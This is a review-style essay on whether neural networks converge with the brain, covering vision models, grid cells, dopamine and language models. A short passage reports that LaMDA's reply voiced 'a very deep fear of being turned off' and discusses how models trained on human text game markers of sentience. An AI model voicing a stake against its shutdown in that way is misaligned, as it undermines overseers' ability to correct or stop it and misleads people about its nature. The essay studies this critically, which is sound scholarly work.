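| Layout | Score before training | Score after training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Convolutional | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
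| Advantage of convolution | 0.20 | 0.02 | |

Going from an untrained transformer to a trained convolutional network improves the match by 0.35. If we change the layout first, convolution contributes 0.20 and training 0.15. If we train first, training contributes 0.33 and convolution only 0.02. Averaged over the two orders, convolution contributes 0.11 and training 0.24. An untrained convolutional network as the only control would have suggested that the layout supplies 0.35 of the final 0.50, although a trained transformer reaches 0.48 without it.

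This pattern would be good evidence for convergence, because a borrowed layout can't explain why trained transformers match the brain. The large gain from training shows that it can make up for the missing layout. The pattern would also explain how untrained convolutional networks can do so well even if training matters, since convolution would build in some of what a transformer has to learn from pictures.

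No single experiment has yet filled in such a table for IT with measured values, and Kazemian's and Höfling's studies used different recordings. At V1, Leutenegger compared six larger networks, including a vision transformer, before and after training on photographs. All six matched the scans of eight people better after training. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied the size of transformers, the amount of training and the type of images, and found that each affected the match with human brain recordings.

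Of the 47 models, 26 differ from one another only in the task they learned. They share one convolutional layout, ResNet-50, and were trained on the same four million indoor scenes. These 26 consistently scored below all the others. Other networks with the same layout did much better, so the narrow range of training images may explain the low scores. Höfling and colleagues cite earlier work by Colin Conwell and colleagues, which found that the variety of a network's "visual diet" affected its match with the brain more consistently than architecture did. The common constraint behind the high scores may therefore be the statistics of natural scenes as much as the demands of any one task.

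### Equal scores and unequal patterns

Höfling and colleagues take the similar scores as evidence that the scores distinguish poorly between models, rather than as a sign of convergence. They treat a model as equivalent to the best one if its average score falls within the best model's margin of error, which they estimate by resampling the ten people. With so few people, the margin is fairly wide. Models that differ in important ways can therefore fall inside it, and for most brain regions several did.

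When the researchers used weighted sums, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This may only mean that the test is too easy. A good model of V1 should predict V1 much better than later areas, because later areas respond to more complex features, but the V-JEPA models predicted early and late areas about equally well. They contain enough information to reconstruct the activity of many regions, but no part of them works like any particular region.

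To test for this, Höfling and colleagues measured how well one person's activity in a region such as V1 matched the activity in every visual region of another person. The resulting list of scores is the region's alignment pattern. These patterns were very stable from person to person and differed between regions. For several regions, including V1, V2 and V3, the alignment patterns also resembled the pattern of nerve fibres connecting the region to others, which the researchers took from scans of 1,065 people.

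A layer that performs the same function as V1 should have V1's pattern. Höfling and colleagues therefore computed the same list for the layer of each model that best matched a region, and correlated it with the region's list. No model matched the human brain as closely as human brains matched each other. The models with the highest individual scores often did not have the most similar patterns, and the V-JEPA models did badly for most regions. For most regions, few models were among the best on both measures.

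The alignment patterns weaken the case for convergence on a shared function. If two networks match IT equally well but relate differently to the rest of the visual system, at least one of them has not converged on IT's causal role, because that role depends on those relations. The test is indirect, since it measures which activities resemble each other rather than which parts affect which. A model could carry out some of the same operations as the brain and still fail the test because its layers divide up the work differently from the brain's regions.

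Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may share a general-purpose description of natural scenes, which many different mechanisms could then use. This would explain why diverse models all reach moderate scores and then diverge. It would also fit a recent finding they cite, that improvements in recognition no longer bring a better match with the brain. On this view, brains and networks converged on a description of the input, but the operations that turn it into a decision about which object is present may differ.

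*Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) tested networks for 14 qualitative properties of biological vision and found that architecture influenced these more strongly than training or data did. ResNets clustered together, and two networks that engineers had modified to be more like the brain ended up close to the ordinary ResNets with similar architectures. Networks with different architectures can therefore get the same overall score and still differ recognisably in these properties.

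### Which parts of the similarity were discovered

Engineers built local filters, pooling and the sequence of layers into convolutional networks, and these features partly explain why the order of layers roughly matches the order of visual areas. Most of the overall match with V1 is also unlikely to have been discovered through training, because random weights in a convolutional layout achieve much of it. In Leutenegger's scans, a coarse map of brightness and contrast did even better. The edge-detecting filters are different, because random weights don't form orderly edge detectors.

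Training has also failed to produce some features of V1. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, point out that even the best networks could not explain some properties that arise from V1's circuits. The researchers had to add components by hand, such as one that makes the surroundings of a patch counteract the response to its centre. If recognising objects required these properties in every visual system, ordinary training should have produced them.

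The improvement that training brings in the higher visual areas is the part of the match most likely to have been discovered rather than built in. In people, trained networks predict these areas better than untrained ones do, and for Leutenegger's small network the improvement held in all eight. The engineers of the early networks had no IT recordings to match, and transformers reach similar scores without the convolutional layout. The case is more doubtful for monkey IT, where very wide random networks sometimes rivalled AlexNet.

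This improvement is evidence that pictures and visual tasks lead different systems to similar responses. It is weaker evidence that a deep layer has the causal role of IT. A layer with that role should still resemble IT when the objects are unfamiliar, since people process unfamiliar objects with the same neural circuits as ordinary ones. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam also tested their 14 networks on artificial objects that belong to no familiar category. None of the networks fully matched even the early visual areas for these objects, and only one fully matched any of the higher areas.

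## Whether a match was found or arranged: grid cells, dopamine and image features

Researchers can build a resemblance into a network through the answers they train it to give, as well as through its layout. This is easy to miss because nobody designed the individual units that end up resembling neurons. Whether researchers did this is the main issue in a long dispute about grid cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of the points that form a triangular lattice over the ground.

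Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain that grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module fire at places that form the same lattice, but each cell's lattice is shifted by a different amount, so some cell is active wherever the animal stands. A rat has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, fire at one or several places that form no regular pattern.

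Grid cells probably help with path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. A person crossing a dark room can do this by repeatedly updating an estimate:

new position = old position + velocity × time elapsed

Path integration estimates position without landmarks, but its errors accumulate. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which researchers removed a type of receptor from the brains of mice. This disrupted the mice's grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

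### The 2018 reports

If path integration requires grid cells, a network that learns the task should develop them without help. In 2018 two groups reported that this happens. Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks that received a simulated animal's velocity at each step and had to output its coordinates. Some units developed grid-like firing patterns. Banino and colleagues trained a more complicated network to output the activity of simulated place cells, and wrote that grid-like units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

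The networks' lattices did not match those of grid cells very well, although the reports had looked like strong evidence of convergence. Neither group had trained its networks on recordings of grid cells, and a triangular lattice is unlikely to arise by accident. But Cueva and Wei's lattices were often square. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) checked Banino and colleagues' units with a grid score, which measures how well a firing pattern matches itself after a 60-degree rotation. The units scored no higher than smoothed random noise.

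Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular triangular lattices from a simpler network, mainly by preventing the units' activity from falling below zero. They concluded that such lattices arise in networks trained to path-integrate under simple, biologically plausible constraints.

### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete estimated how often a network trained on path integration develops grid cells. They trained over 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of recurrent network, the function each unit applies to its input, the training procedure and how the network's output had to encode position. They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit exceeded a threshold grid score. They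 also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells in earlier reports, which made the search more likely to find them.

According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned to path-integrate, but only about 10% of those had any grid-like units. Networks can therefore path-integrate without grid cells. Whether grid-like units formed depended largely on how a network had to encode its output. They did not form when networks had to report two coordinates, a distance and an angle, or the activity of place cells with simple bell-shaped firing fields, but they did when the target firing fields had a more elaborate shape.

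### How the output code produces a lattice

In a place-cell code, each output unit has a preferred place. The simplest version makes its target activity fall with the distance d from that place along a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the bump. A difference of Gaussians subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one, which usually makes the target positive near the preferred place and negative in a ring around it. A difference of softmaxes is similar, but it first scales the narrow bumps and the wide bumps so that each set adds up to 1 across all the output units.

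The hidden units, which lie between input and output, must produce these targets through weighted sums. If their total activity is limited, they do best by representing the patterns that account for most of the variation in the targets. When the bumps have the same shape everywhere, these patterns are waves, which look like evenly spaced stripes across the floor. A wave of length λ has a strength of exp(−2π²σ² ÷ λ²) in a bump scaled to a total of 1. The table applies this formula to a narrow bump (σ = 12 cm) and a wide one (σ = 24 cm), the widths that worked best for producing grids.

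| Wavelength | Strength in narrow bump | Strength in wide bump | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform activity, no stripes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 cm | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 120 cm | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 80 cm | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 50 cm | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 30 cm | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

In a single bump, longer waves are always stronger, so no particular spacing stands out. Subtracting the wide bump from the narrow one cancels the uniform part and weakens the long waves. The narrow bump contains hardly any short waves, so the strongest ones left are about 80 cm long. These are equally strong in every direction, so a hidden unit can combine them into squares, triangles or irregular patterns and reproduce the targets equally well.

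The ban on negative activity favours triangular lattices over square ones. Two waves at right angles, each varying between 1 and −1, add up to a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. Three such waves 60 degrees apart can form a triangular lattice with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5, so less of the pattern is lost when a unit's activity cannot go below zero. Sorscher and colleagues prove that a penalty on negative activity favours such sets of three waves.

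This explanation doesn't involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues also trained a network that received place-cell activity instead of velocity and didn't path-integrate. With the same kind of targets and constraint, it developed the same triangular lattices.

### Spacing, modules and realistic place cells

If both bumps become twice as wide, the strongest wavelength doubles. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattice spacing did increase steadily with the width they chose for the targets. The spacing in a trained network is therefore not a prediction about the brain.

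The difference between the bumps also has a single strongest wavelength, which explains why almost all the networks with lattices had only one module. To imitate several modules, Schaeffer and colleagues pooled networks trained with different target widths. The ratios between neighbouring spacings in the pooled networks were closer to 1 than to the roughly 1.4 they give for the brain.

Grids formed only with a narrow range of targets. Earlier papers had described the target as a difference between two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. When two Gaussians are equally high, the wider one has a larger total, so the uniform part no longer cancels and outweighs every wave. Networks trained on the equal-height version formed no grids. Schaeffer and colleagues tried many other relative heights within the range where a lattice is theoretically possible. Only one of 1,086 training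 runs did better than the softmax version, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different random starting weights did poorly.

Real place cells have firing fields of different sizes, and many have more than one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units these features, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid cells. They think it highly improbable that models of path integration would have predicted grid cells "had they not already been known to exist".

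### The reply and the rebuttals

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that the results were entirely consistent with their theory, because triangular lattices appeared exactly when the theory predicted them. They had already identified the negative surround and the ban on negative activity as essential. But if the lattice depends on these conditions, a network's success at path integration does not explain why the lattice appears.

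Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, argued that Sorscher and colleagues had a theory of the training targets, not of path integration. They also disputed three of its claims:

- **Simple Gaussian targets.** The reply included new code that produced lattices from these targets. The lattices were square, and they came from a more complex network that used heavy dropout. With less dropout, or a different learning rate, the lattices disappeared while path integration remained accurate.
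- **Robustness.** The reply reported that lattices were robust to changes in the width of the softmax targets, but tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm. Between 8 and 20 cm, the lattices were highly sensitive to the width, even in networks as large as those in the reply.
- **The ban on negative activity.** According to the theory, this should favour triangular lattices over square ones. In practice, it increased the scores for both, and many networks contained units of each kind.

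In a second rebuttal, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) used recordings from animals to test two conditions that the targets must meet if they represent place cells. The first is that the cells as a group treat all parts of the floor alike. In 320 recording sessions, the activity of real place cells departed significantly from this pattern. The second is a negative surround, and they found no sign of one in the published recordings they collected of voltage inside place cells.

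Sorscher and colleagues had suggested that the targets might instead correspond to the signals that place cells receive from grid cells. One version of this suggestion concerns the combined input from many grid cells, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no dataset or technique that could test it. The animal data therefore count against the most natural reading of the theory but do not refute every version.

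Dorrell and Whittington don't think the sensitivity to settings rules out the explanation, because the brain could use the settings that work. They see a more serious problem in the negative surround, which the explanation requires but place cells do not seem to have. This objection is stronger because researchers can look for a negative surround in an animal.

These networks had nevertheless seemed to match the brain well by another measure, since weighted sums of their units predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this result is poor evidence about grid cells. Networks whose activity contained more independent patterns predicted the recordings better, possibly because the weighted sums had more patterns to combine.

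### Which demands lead to which properties

Path integration may still be part of the explanation. Dorrell and Whittington reviewed theories of which code for position would be best under given demands, and they conclude that grid cells meet three demands: the code must identify positions accurately, be easy to update after a movement, and work with low firing rates that never go below zero.

The need for easy updating explains why the cells in a module share one lattice. Suppose a cell fires in twenty places and the animal moves 10 cm north from one of them. A cell with the same lattice shifted 10 cm north should fire next, whichever of the twenty places the animal started from. If the cells had unrelated firing places, the brain would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells. Theories that assume only that the code is efficient can also produce triangular lattices,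 but those lattices fall into groups rotated by about 30 degrees from each other, which experiments have not found in a module.

The number of modules depends on how the theory measures accuracy. N cells that are either on or off can distinguish N positions if each cell marks one position, and up to 2ᴺ if combinations of cells mark positions, but reading a combination requires a nonlinear step. Under a linear measure, a code's score keeps rising as it further separates positions that are already easy to tell apart. A nonlinear measure stops increasing the score once two positions are distinct enough, so the code improves where positions are still easy to confuse. The table shows the best codes that Dorrell and Whittington found when neurons are scarce.

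| Measure of accuracy | No need for path integration | Need for path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular firing places | Several modules of grid cells |

When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in all four cases. Path integration therefore helps explain grid cells only when neurons are scarce, and explaining several modules also requires a nonlinear measure. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two theories of this kind in which several modules of shifted lattices are the best solution, and both use the same nonlinear measure.

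No such theory yet accounts for conjunctive cells, which fire only when the animal is at a point of the lattice and facing a particular direction. In older, hand-designed models, these cells update the estimate of the animal's position by passing activity from one grid cell to another whose lattice is shifted a step in the direction of movement. Estimates of the connections between real cells fit this arrangement.

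In trained recurrent networks, cells that fire in parallel bands appear to update the estimate of position, and the network can path-integrate without its grid cells. These grid cells reproduce the lattice firing pattern, but they do not have the causal role that grid cells seem to have in the brain.

The activity of a whole module may be a better place to look for convergence. Because a lattice repeats, an animal that walks far enough in certain directions returns the module to its starting state, so the possible states together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the torus from the facts that movements can be added in any order with the same result and that firing rates are limited. Their derivation does not yield the triangular firing pattern of single cells. When they built a torus into a simple network, that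 pattern formed only if the torus was of intermediate size. Researchers have found a torus in recordings of grid cells, and Sorscher and colleagues found one in their trained network.

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) also avoided the disputed place-cell targets in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*. They trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what a simulated animal would sense next from incomplete observations and its own movements. The units obeyed Dale's law, so each had only excitatory or only inhibitory connections to other units. The main network developed 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like ones. Ten repetitions with different random starting weights produced an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.

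This answers the strongest objection to the earlier networks, but the result still depends on other choices. Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When training could adjust each unit's offset, none remained. Wang and colleagues first combined existing models of the two cell types, found no triangular lattices, and then added the new constraints. Grid-like units also formed when the network received no movement signal, because it could infer movement from changes in what the animal sensed. The grid-like units formed only one module, as in most earlier networks.

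### What someone who did not know the answer would have predicted

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist quoted by the McGovern Institute, says that researchers who train a network first and then check whether the brain works the same way learn something whatever the outcome. He considers getting a network to reproduce a known result, which he calls "postdiction", less impressive because networks have so many adjustable settings.

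This suggests testing any claim of convergence by asking whether someone who did not know the biological answer could have predicted the result. Suppose a researcher had trained networks to path-integrate in 2000, five years before grid cells were discovered. The obvious targets would have been coordinates or simple bumps. The researcher would have had no clear reason to subtract a second set of bumps with exactly the same total, or to check the units for 60-degree symmetry. The networks would have learned the task, but probably nobody would have predicted a triangular lattice.

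A less specific prediction, that the code repeats, passes the test. Dorrell and Whittington note that before grid cells were discovered, theorists working on path integration had proposed that the brain uses a repeating code for space, because a limited number of neurons has to cover unlimited ground. Those theorists expected a square lattice, so the task gave them good reason to predict repetition but not a triangular pattern.

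Wang and colleagues make a prediction that new recordings could test. When a rat moves from an open arena into a maze of narrow corridors, its grid patterns break up, and their network reproduces this known result. In the network, place cells keep firing at the same locations, which the original experiment did not report. If new recordings confirm this, the match will be better evidence than the lattice itself.

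A training process can be independent of biological data even when the researchers already know the biological result. Nobody trained the disputed networks on recordings of grid cells, but the researchers who chose the targets and the measure of success knew what grid cells look like. Like a search through many models, that knowledge makes a match more likely even if the functions differ, so a match is weaker evidence of a shared function when the researchers knew the biological result beforehand.

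### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

In some cases the machine came first. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s as a way for a program to learn to predict rewards. They drew on theories of animal conditioning, including one by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in which animals learn from an outcome only to the extent that it surprises them. The program learns from an error:

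error = r + γV(now) − V(before)

where r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward that the program predicts at a given moment, and γ is a number of at most 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Each error adjusts the earlier prediction.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and is always followed by juice with a value of 1. With γ = 1, the errors are as follows.

| Event | Error before training | Error after training |
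|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 1 |
| Juice arrives after the light | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 1. The juice then produces no error. If it doesn't arrive, the error is negative.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matched recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when the monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If no juice came, their activity dropped below normal at about the time it was due.

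The match was partly arranged, because the method was based on how animals learn, and some part of an animal's brain has to produce that learning. A researcher who knew only the behaviour could have expected a surprise signal somewhere in the brain. But Sutton and Barto did not design the equation to fit dopamine neurons, and Schultz's laboratory published much of the relevant evidence in the early 1990s, after the method existed. Someone who knew the equation but not the recordings could have predicted the shift from juice to signal and the timing of the drop. The comparison was made in 1997, after the recordings, but the equation left little room for adjustment.

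In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested directly whether dopamine signals cause learning. Normally a rat learns little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward. When the researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of the expected reward, the rats learned about the new cue, as they should if the activation acts as a positive prediction error.

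Researchers still disagree about whether the equation explains dopamine release. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice and argued that it better fits a different method, in which the animal looks back from a reward to identify its likely causes. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory and its collaborators have since replied that temporal-difference learning can explain key results of this kind if the model represents the stages of the task properly. They may be right, but their reply makes the theory more flexible than it was in 1997, because researchers must now also decide how the animal divides up the task.

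### Distributional learning in mouse dopamine neurons

The next case depended less on animal psychology. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published a version that predicts the probability of each possible reward, and it performed considerably better on Atari games.

One way to learn such a distribution is to use many predictors that respond unequally to good and bad surprises. Suppose that the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor moves up by a fraction a of each positive error and down by a fraction b of each negative one. It settles where the two balance:

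a × (10 − V) = b × V, so V = 10a ÷ (a + b)

If a and b are equal, V settles at 5, the average. It settles at 8, an optimistic prediction, if a is four times b, and at 2, a pessimistic one, if b is four times a. Together, the predictors carry information about the range of rewards that an average alone does not.

In 2020, Dabney, Uchida and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from dopamine neurons in mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without knowing which. If all the neurons signal the error in the same average prediction, they should switch from reduced to increased firing at about the same amount. If the brain uses a distributional code, the switching points should differ, and neurons with high switching points should respond relatively more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones.

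The recordings showed both patterns. The switching points differed consistently between neurons and were related to how unequally each neuron responded to good and bad surprises. Dabney and colleagues also reconstructed the approximate distribution of rewards from the responses.

This result does well on the test of prior ignorance. The engineers had built the method to improve performance, and it implied a relationship between two properties of a neuron that the usual theory did not. The main prediction came from the algorithm, although the recordings already existed and the researchers could have chosen their analysis after seeing the data. The prediction also went against the prevailing view, since an earlier analysis from Uchida's laboratory had stressed how similarly dopamine neurons respond.

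The purpose of this variety is less certain. In 2024 Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma argued that neurons with a limited number of spikes would show similar variety if they reported rewards as efficiently as possible. The same pattern could therefore serve a different function.

Evidence from another part of the circuit supports the distributional account. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues reported recordings from the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, in mice that had learned which smells predicted more or less variable rewards. Neurons there carried information about the variability as well as the average. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted the information about the distribution but not about the average. This makes it more likely that dopamine helps the brain learn distributions, as the algorithm does.

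### High-low frequency detectors

Single features of a trained network can also suggest what to look for in a brain. In 2021 Ludwig Schubert and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors, a group of units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. These units respond when one side of a small patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Schubert and colleagues traced the weights and found that the units combine signals from earlier units that detect fine or coarse patterns, with excitation from one side and inhibition from the other. They found similar units in several other networks. They suggested that the units help find the boundaries of objects, since an object in focus often stands in front of a blurred background.

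In 2023 Ding and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the primary visual cortex of mice. They started from recordings of how neurons responded to natural images, not from the units in InceptionV1, and fitted a network to predict the responses. They used this network to generate varied images that should all strongly excite the same neuron, then showed the images to the mice to check. For many neurons, the images had two parts, one that could contain a texture in any position and one that had to contain a fixed pattern. The division between the parts tended to fall where fine and coarse detail met in natural images, and Ding and colleagues also suggested that this division helps to detect boundaries.

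Someone who knew only the image network could have predicted neurons sensitive to such a division, and Schubert and colleagues did not choose the network's training to produce that sensitivity. It is therefore much harder to argue that this match was arranged than that the lattices were. The convolutional layout probably made the match somewhat more likely, and only a comparison with an untrained network could show how much.

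The two descriptions also differ. The units in InceptionV1 compare fine with coarse detail, whereas the mouse neurons combine a flexible texture with a fixed pattern, and the two parts often differ in how fine their detail is. Ding and colleagues used a fitted network to find this response pattern, which could have made some patterns easier to discover than others, although their check in living mice guards against patterns that exist only in the model. The comparison so far covers what excites the cells, not whether later stages of the mouse's visual system use these signals to separate objects from their backgrounds.

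## Whether systems trained on human data are independent of humans

The networks that learned to track position had access to human or animal minds only through the researchers who chose their training targets. A language model has far more access, because people wrote nearly all the text it learns from. When its output resembles human reasoning, joking or complaining, the model may have acquired something like the human faculty behind that behaviour, or it may have learned only to reproduce the behaviour.

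### The gaming problem

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models. He had come to believe it was sentient, meaning able to feel. One of its replies mentioned "a very deep fear of being turned off". Google called his claims wholly unfounded and fired him for violating its data security policies.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch use the LaMDA case to explain what they call the gaming problem (YFile, York University's news site, 2023). Gaming occurs when a system without feelings uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that tends to persuade people it has them. It doesn't require intent to deceive. LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of fear and much information about which descriptions people find believable.

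The same problem arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot registers pressure and converts it into an expression modelled on a typical human response. A pained face is good evidence of pain in a person, but it is no evidence that this robot feels pain, because the robot's designers copied the expression from people.

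Scientists look for pain in octopuses and crabs using markers such as tending a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. Unlike a system trained on human data, an octopus has not learned about these markers from human writing. Andrews and Birch argue that if it shows many of them, the best explanation is that it feels pain. They would also take the markers seriously in a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain, because the copy would share the original's functional organisation as well as its behaviour.

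The argument concerns sentience, but it applies equally to functional similarity. Suppose that a language model would write a plea like LaMDA's with probability 0.9 if it had a component that served the same function as human fear, and 0.85 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which raises a starting probability of 20% to only 21%. Further examples add little, because a language model's accounts of fear, hope and pain all have the same rival explanation. By contrast, two independent markers in an octopus, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, have a combined ratio of 25.

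A ratio near 1 isn't evidence that the component is missing, either. Andrews and Birch conclude that researchers need to look below behaviour, at features a system can't game, such as the types of computation it performs.

### Whether text can hand over a mechanism

Text records what people said but not how their brains produced it. Similarly, a program that learns from records of chess games receives the moves but no information about the players' neurons. If a language model turned out to work internally like the brain's language areas, one could argue that training had produced the mechanism independently, even though the behaviour came from people.

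This reply is good for operations but weaker for representations, meaning how a system's activity groups and separates the things it deals with. People write about dogs and cats in similar sentences because they think of them as similar animals. A model that learns which words occur in which sentences will place "dog" near "cat", and a reader's brain presumably does so too. The model and the brain would then match because of what the text contains, although nobody wrote down a brain state. Most comparisons between language models and brains measure representations, so they test the part of the argument where independence is most doubtful.

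### Language models and the brain's language areas

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word, matched the recordings best, as Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) recount in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* In one set, it accounted for all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Many took this as a sign that the brain is also optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models also did surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer design was itself brain-like.

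Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings, concentrating on a set in which people read short passages in a scanner that took one image of the brain after each sentence. The earlier researchers had split the sentences at random into one group for fitting the predictions and another for testing them, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the fitting group. Brain activity drifts slowly, so neighbouring scans resemble each other whatever the person is reading.

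To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that encoded only which passage a sentence came from and how close it was to the other sentences. It beat GPT2-XL and could account for about 82% of GPT2-XL's success in one experiment and 63% in the other. When the researchers kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers roughly reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

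An even simpler explanation, sentence length and position, fully accounted for the untrained model's score. GPT2-XL represents each word or part of a word with a list of numbers, and the researchers added up the lists to represent a sentence. Even with random weights, a step in the first layer gives the numbers a positive average, so longer sentences have larger totals. The model also adds a different pattern for each position in the text, so sentences at the same point in different passages have similar representations. After Feghhi and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, adding the model to sentence length and position did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

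The trained model did better than that, but length, position and fixed word vectors explained most of its score. A fixed word vector gives a word the same list of numbers in every context. Word senses and sentence structure explained a little more. Word vectors are learned from patterns in text, so a match in word meaning could have come from the text. The passages were short, however, and *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) suggests that context may matter more in material with long-range dependencies or ambiguities.

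Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the criticism to a wide range of models and recordings in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). Position and word rate (how quickly the words arrive) predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did, and again fully accounted for the predictions of untrained models. Hadidi and colleagues add that many studies in the field avoid these mistakes. *Open reviews* (2025) also treats the random division of sentences as a fault in one line of papers, so the criticism doesn't apply to every reported match.

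Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter test. A model's features had to predict brain activity better than both simple features of the text and deliberately spoiled versions of the model's own features. One spoiled version shifted the features in time, so that they no longer lined up with the words the person was hearing. If the shifted features predict brain activity just as well, the words can't be responsible for the prediction. The model's features beat the simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons, but passed the whole test in none.

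This result is less damaging than it sounds. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons gave a positive correlation with brain activity, so the analysis may have been poorly suited to finding effects that other researchers detect. Jia also checked whether one set of brain recordings could pass a related test in place of the model. Repeated recordings in one dataset passed easily. In another dataset, which compared different people listening to a podcast, the recordings failed on all nine summary measures, so a language model that fails there does no worse than another person's brain recordings.

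Some matches survive better controls. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) still found correlations between the models' activity and brain scans after compressing that activity to fewer dimensions and after changing the measure of similarity. The correlations appeared only in models trained on human language. This rules out the idea that any large trained network would match, but it also means the match depends on human language. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports that training improved the match in three different types of language model, and that the results depended strongly on which texts the models had learned from.

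The order in which people process a word is harder for a model to learn from human text, because writers don't describe it. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared language model layers at different depths with brain activity at different moments after a word began. The correspondence between depth and time grew stronger as the model received more of the preceding text, from one word up to a thousand, and the predictability of the words alone did not explain it. This is better evidence of a shared way of processing language than a match in word meanings. Still, any system that builds complex features out of simple ones will produce the simple ones first, and stacked layers encourage that order, as they do in convolutional networks.

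### Better models and closer matches

Advocates of convergence also point out that more capable models tend to match the brain more closely. *Alignment between Brains and AI* reports a correlation of 0.89 between ability and brain match across 36 language models, compared with 0.53 across 594 vision models. It might seem that human text led the better language models to the brain's solution more reliably than photographs led the better vision models to it.

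But the brain recordings in that study came from people looking at photographs, and the language models received captions that other people had written for the same photographs. The captions included only what a human observer thought worth mentioning. The 36 models are also not independent of one another, since fourteen belong to the Qwen family and several others are modified copies of models on the list.

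*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) tested how well six models from three families predicted the recorded brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Models with about 14 billion weights did no better overall than those with about 7 billion. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes models that researchers deliberately trained to predict brain activity poorly while remaining good at language modelling. A model can therefore predict text well without scoring well at predicting brain activity, although the training may have left the relevant information in the model in a form the scoring method can't detect.

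### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can also look for convergence by comparing artificial networks with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are becoming more alike because they are approaching the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the events that produce both are the reality outside.

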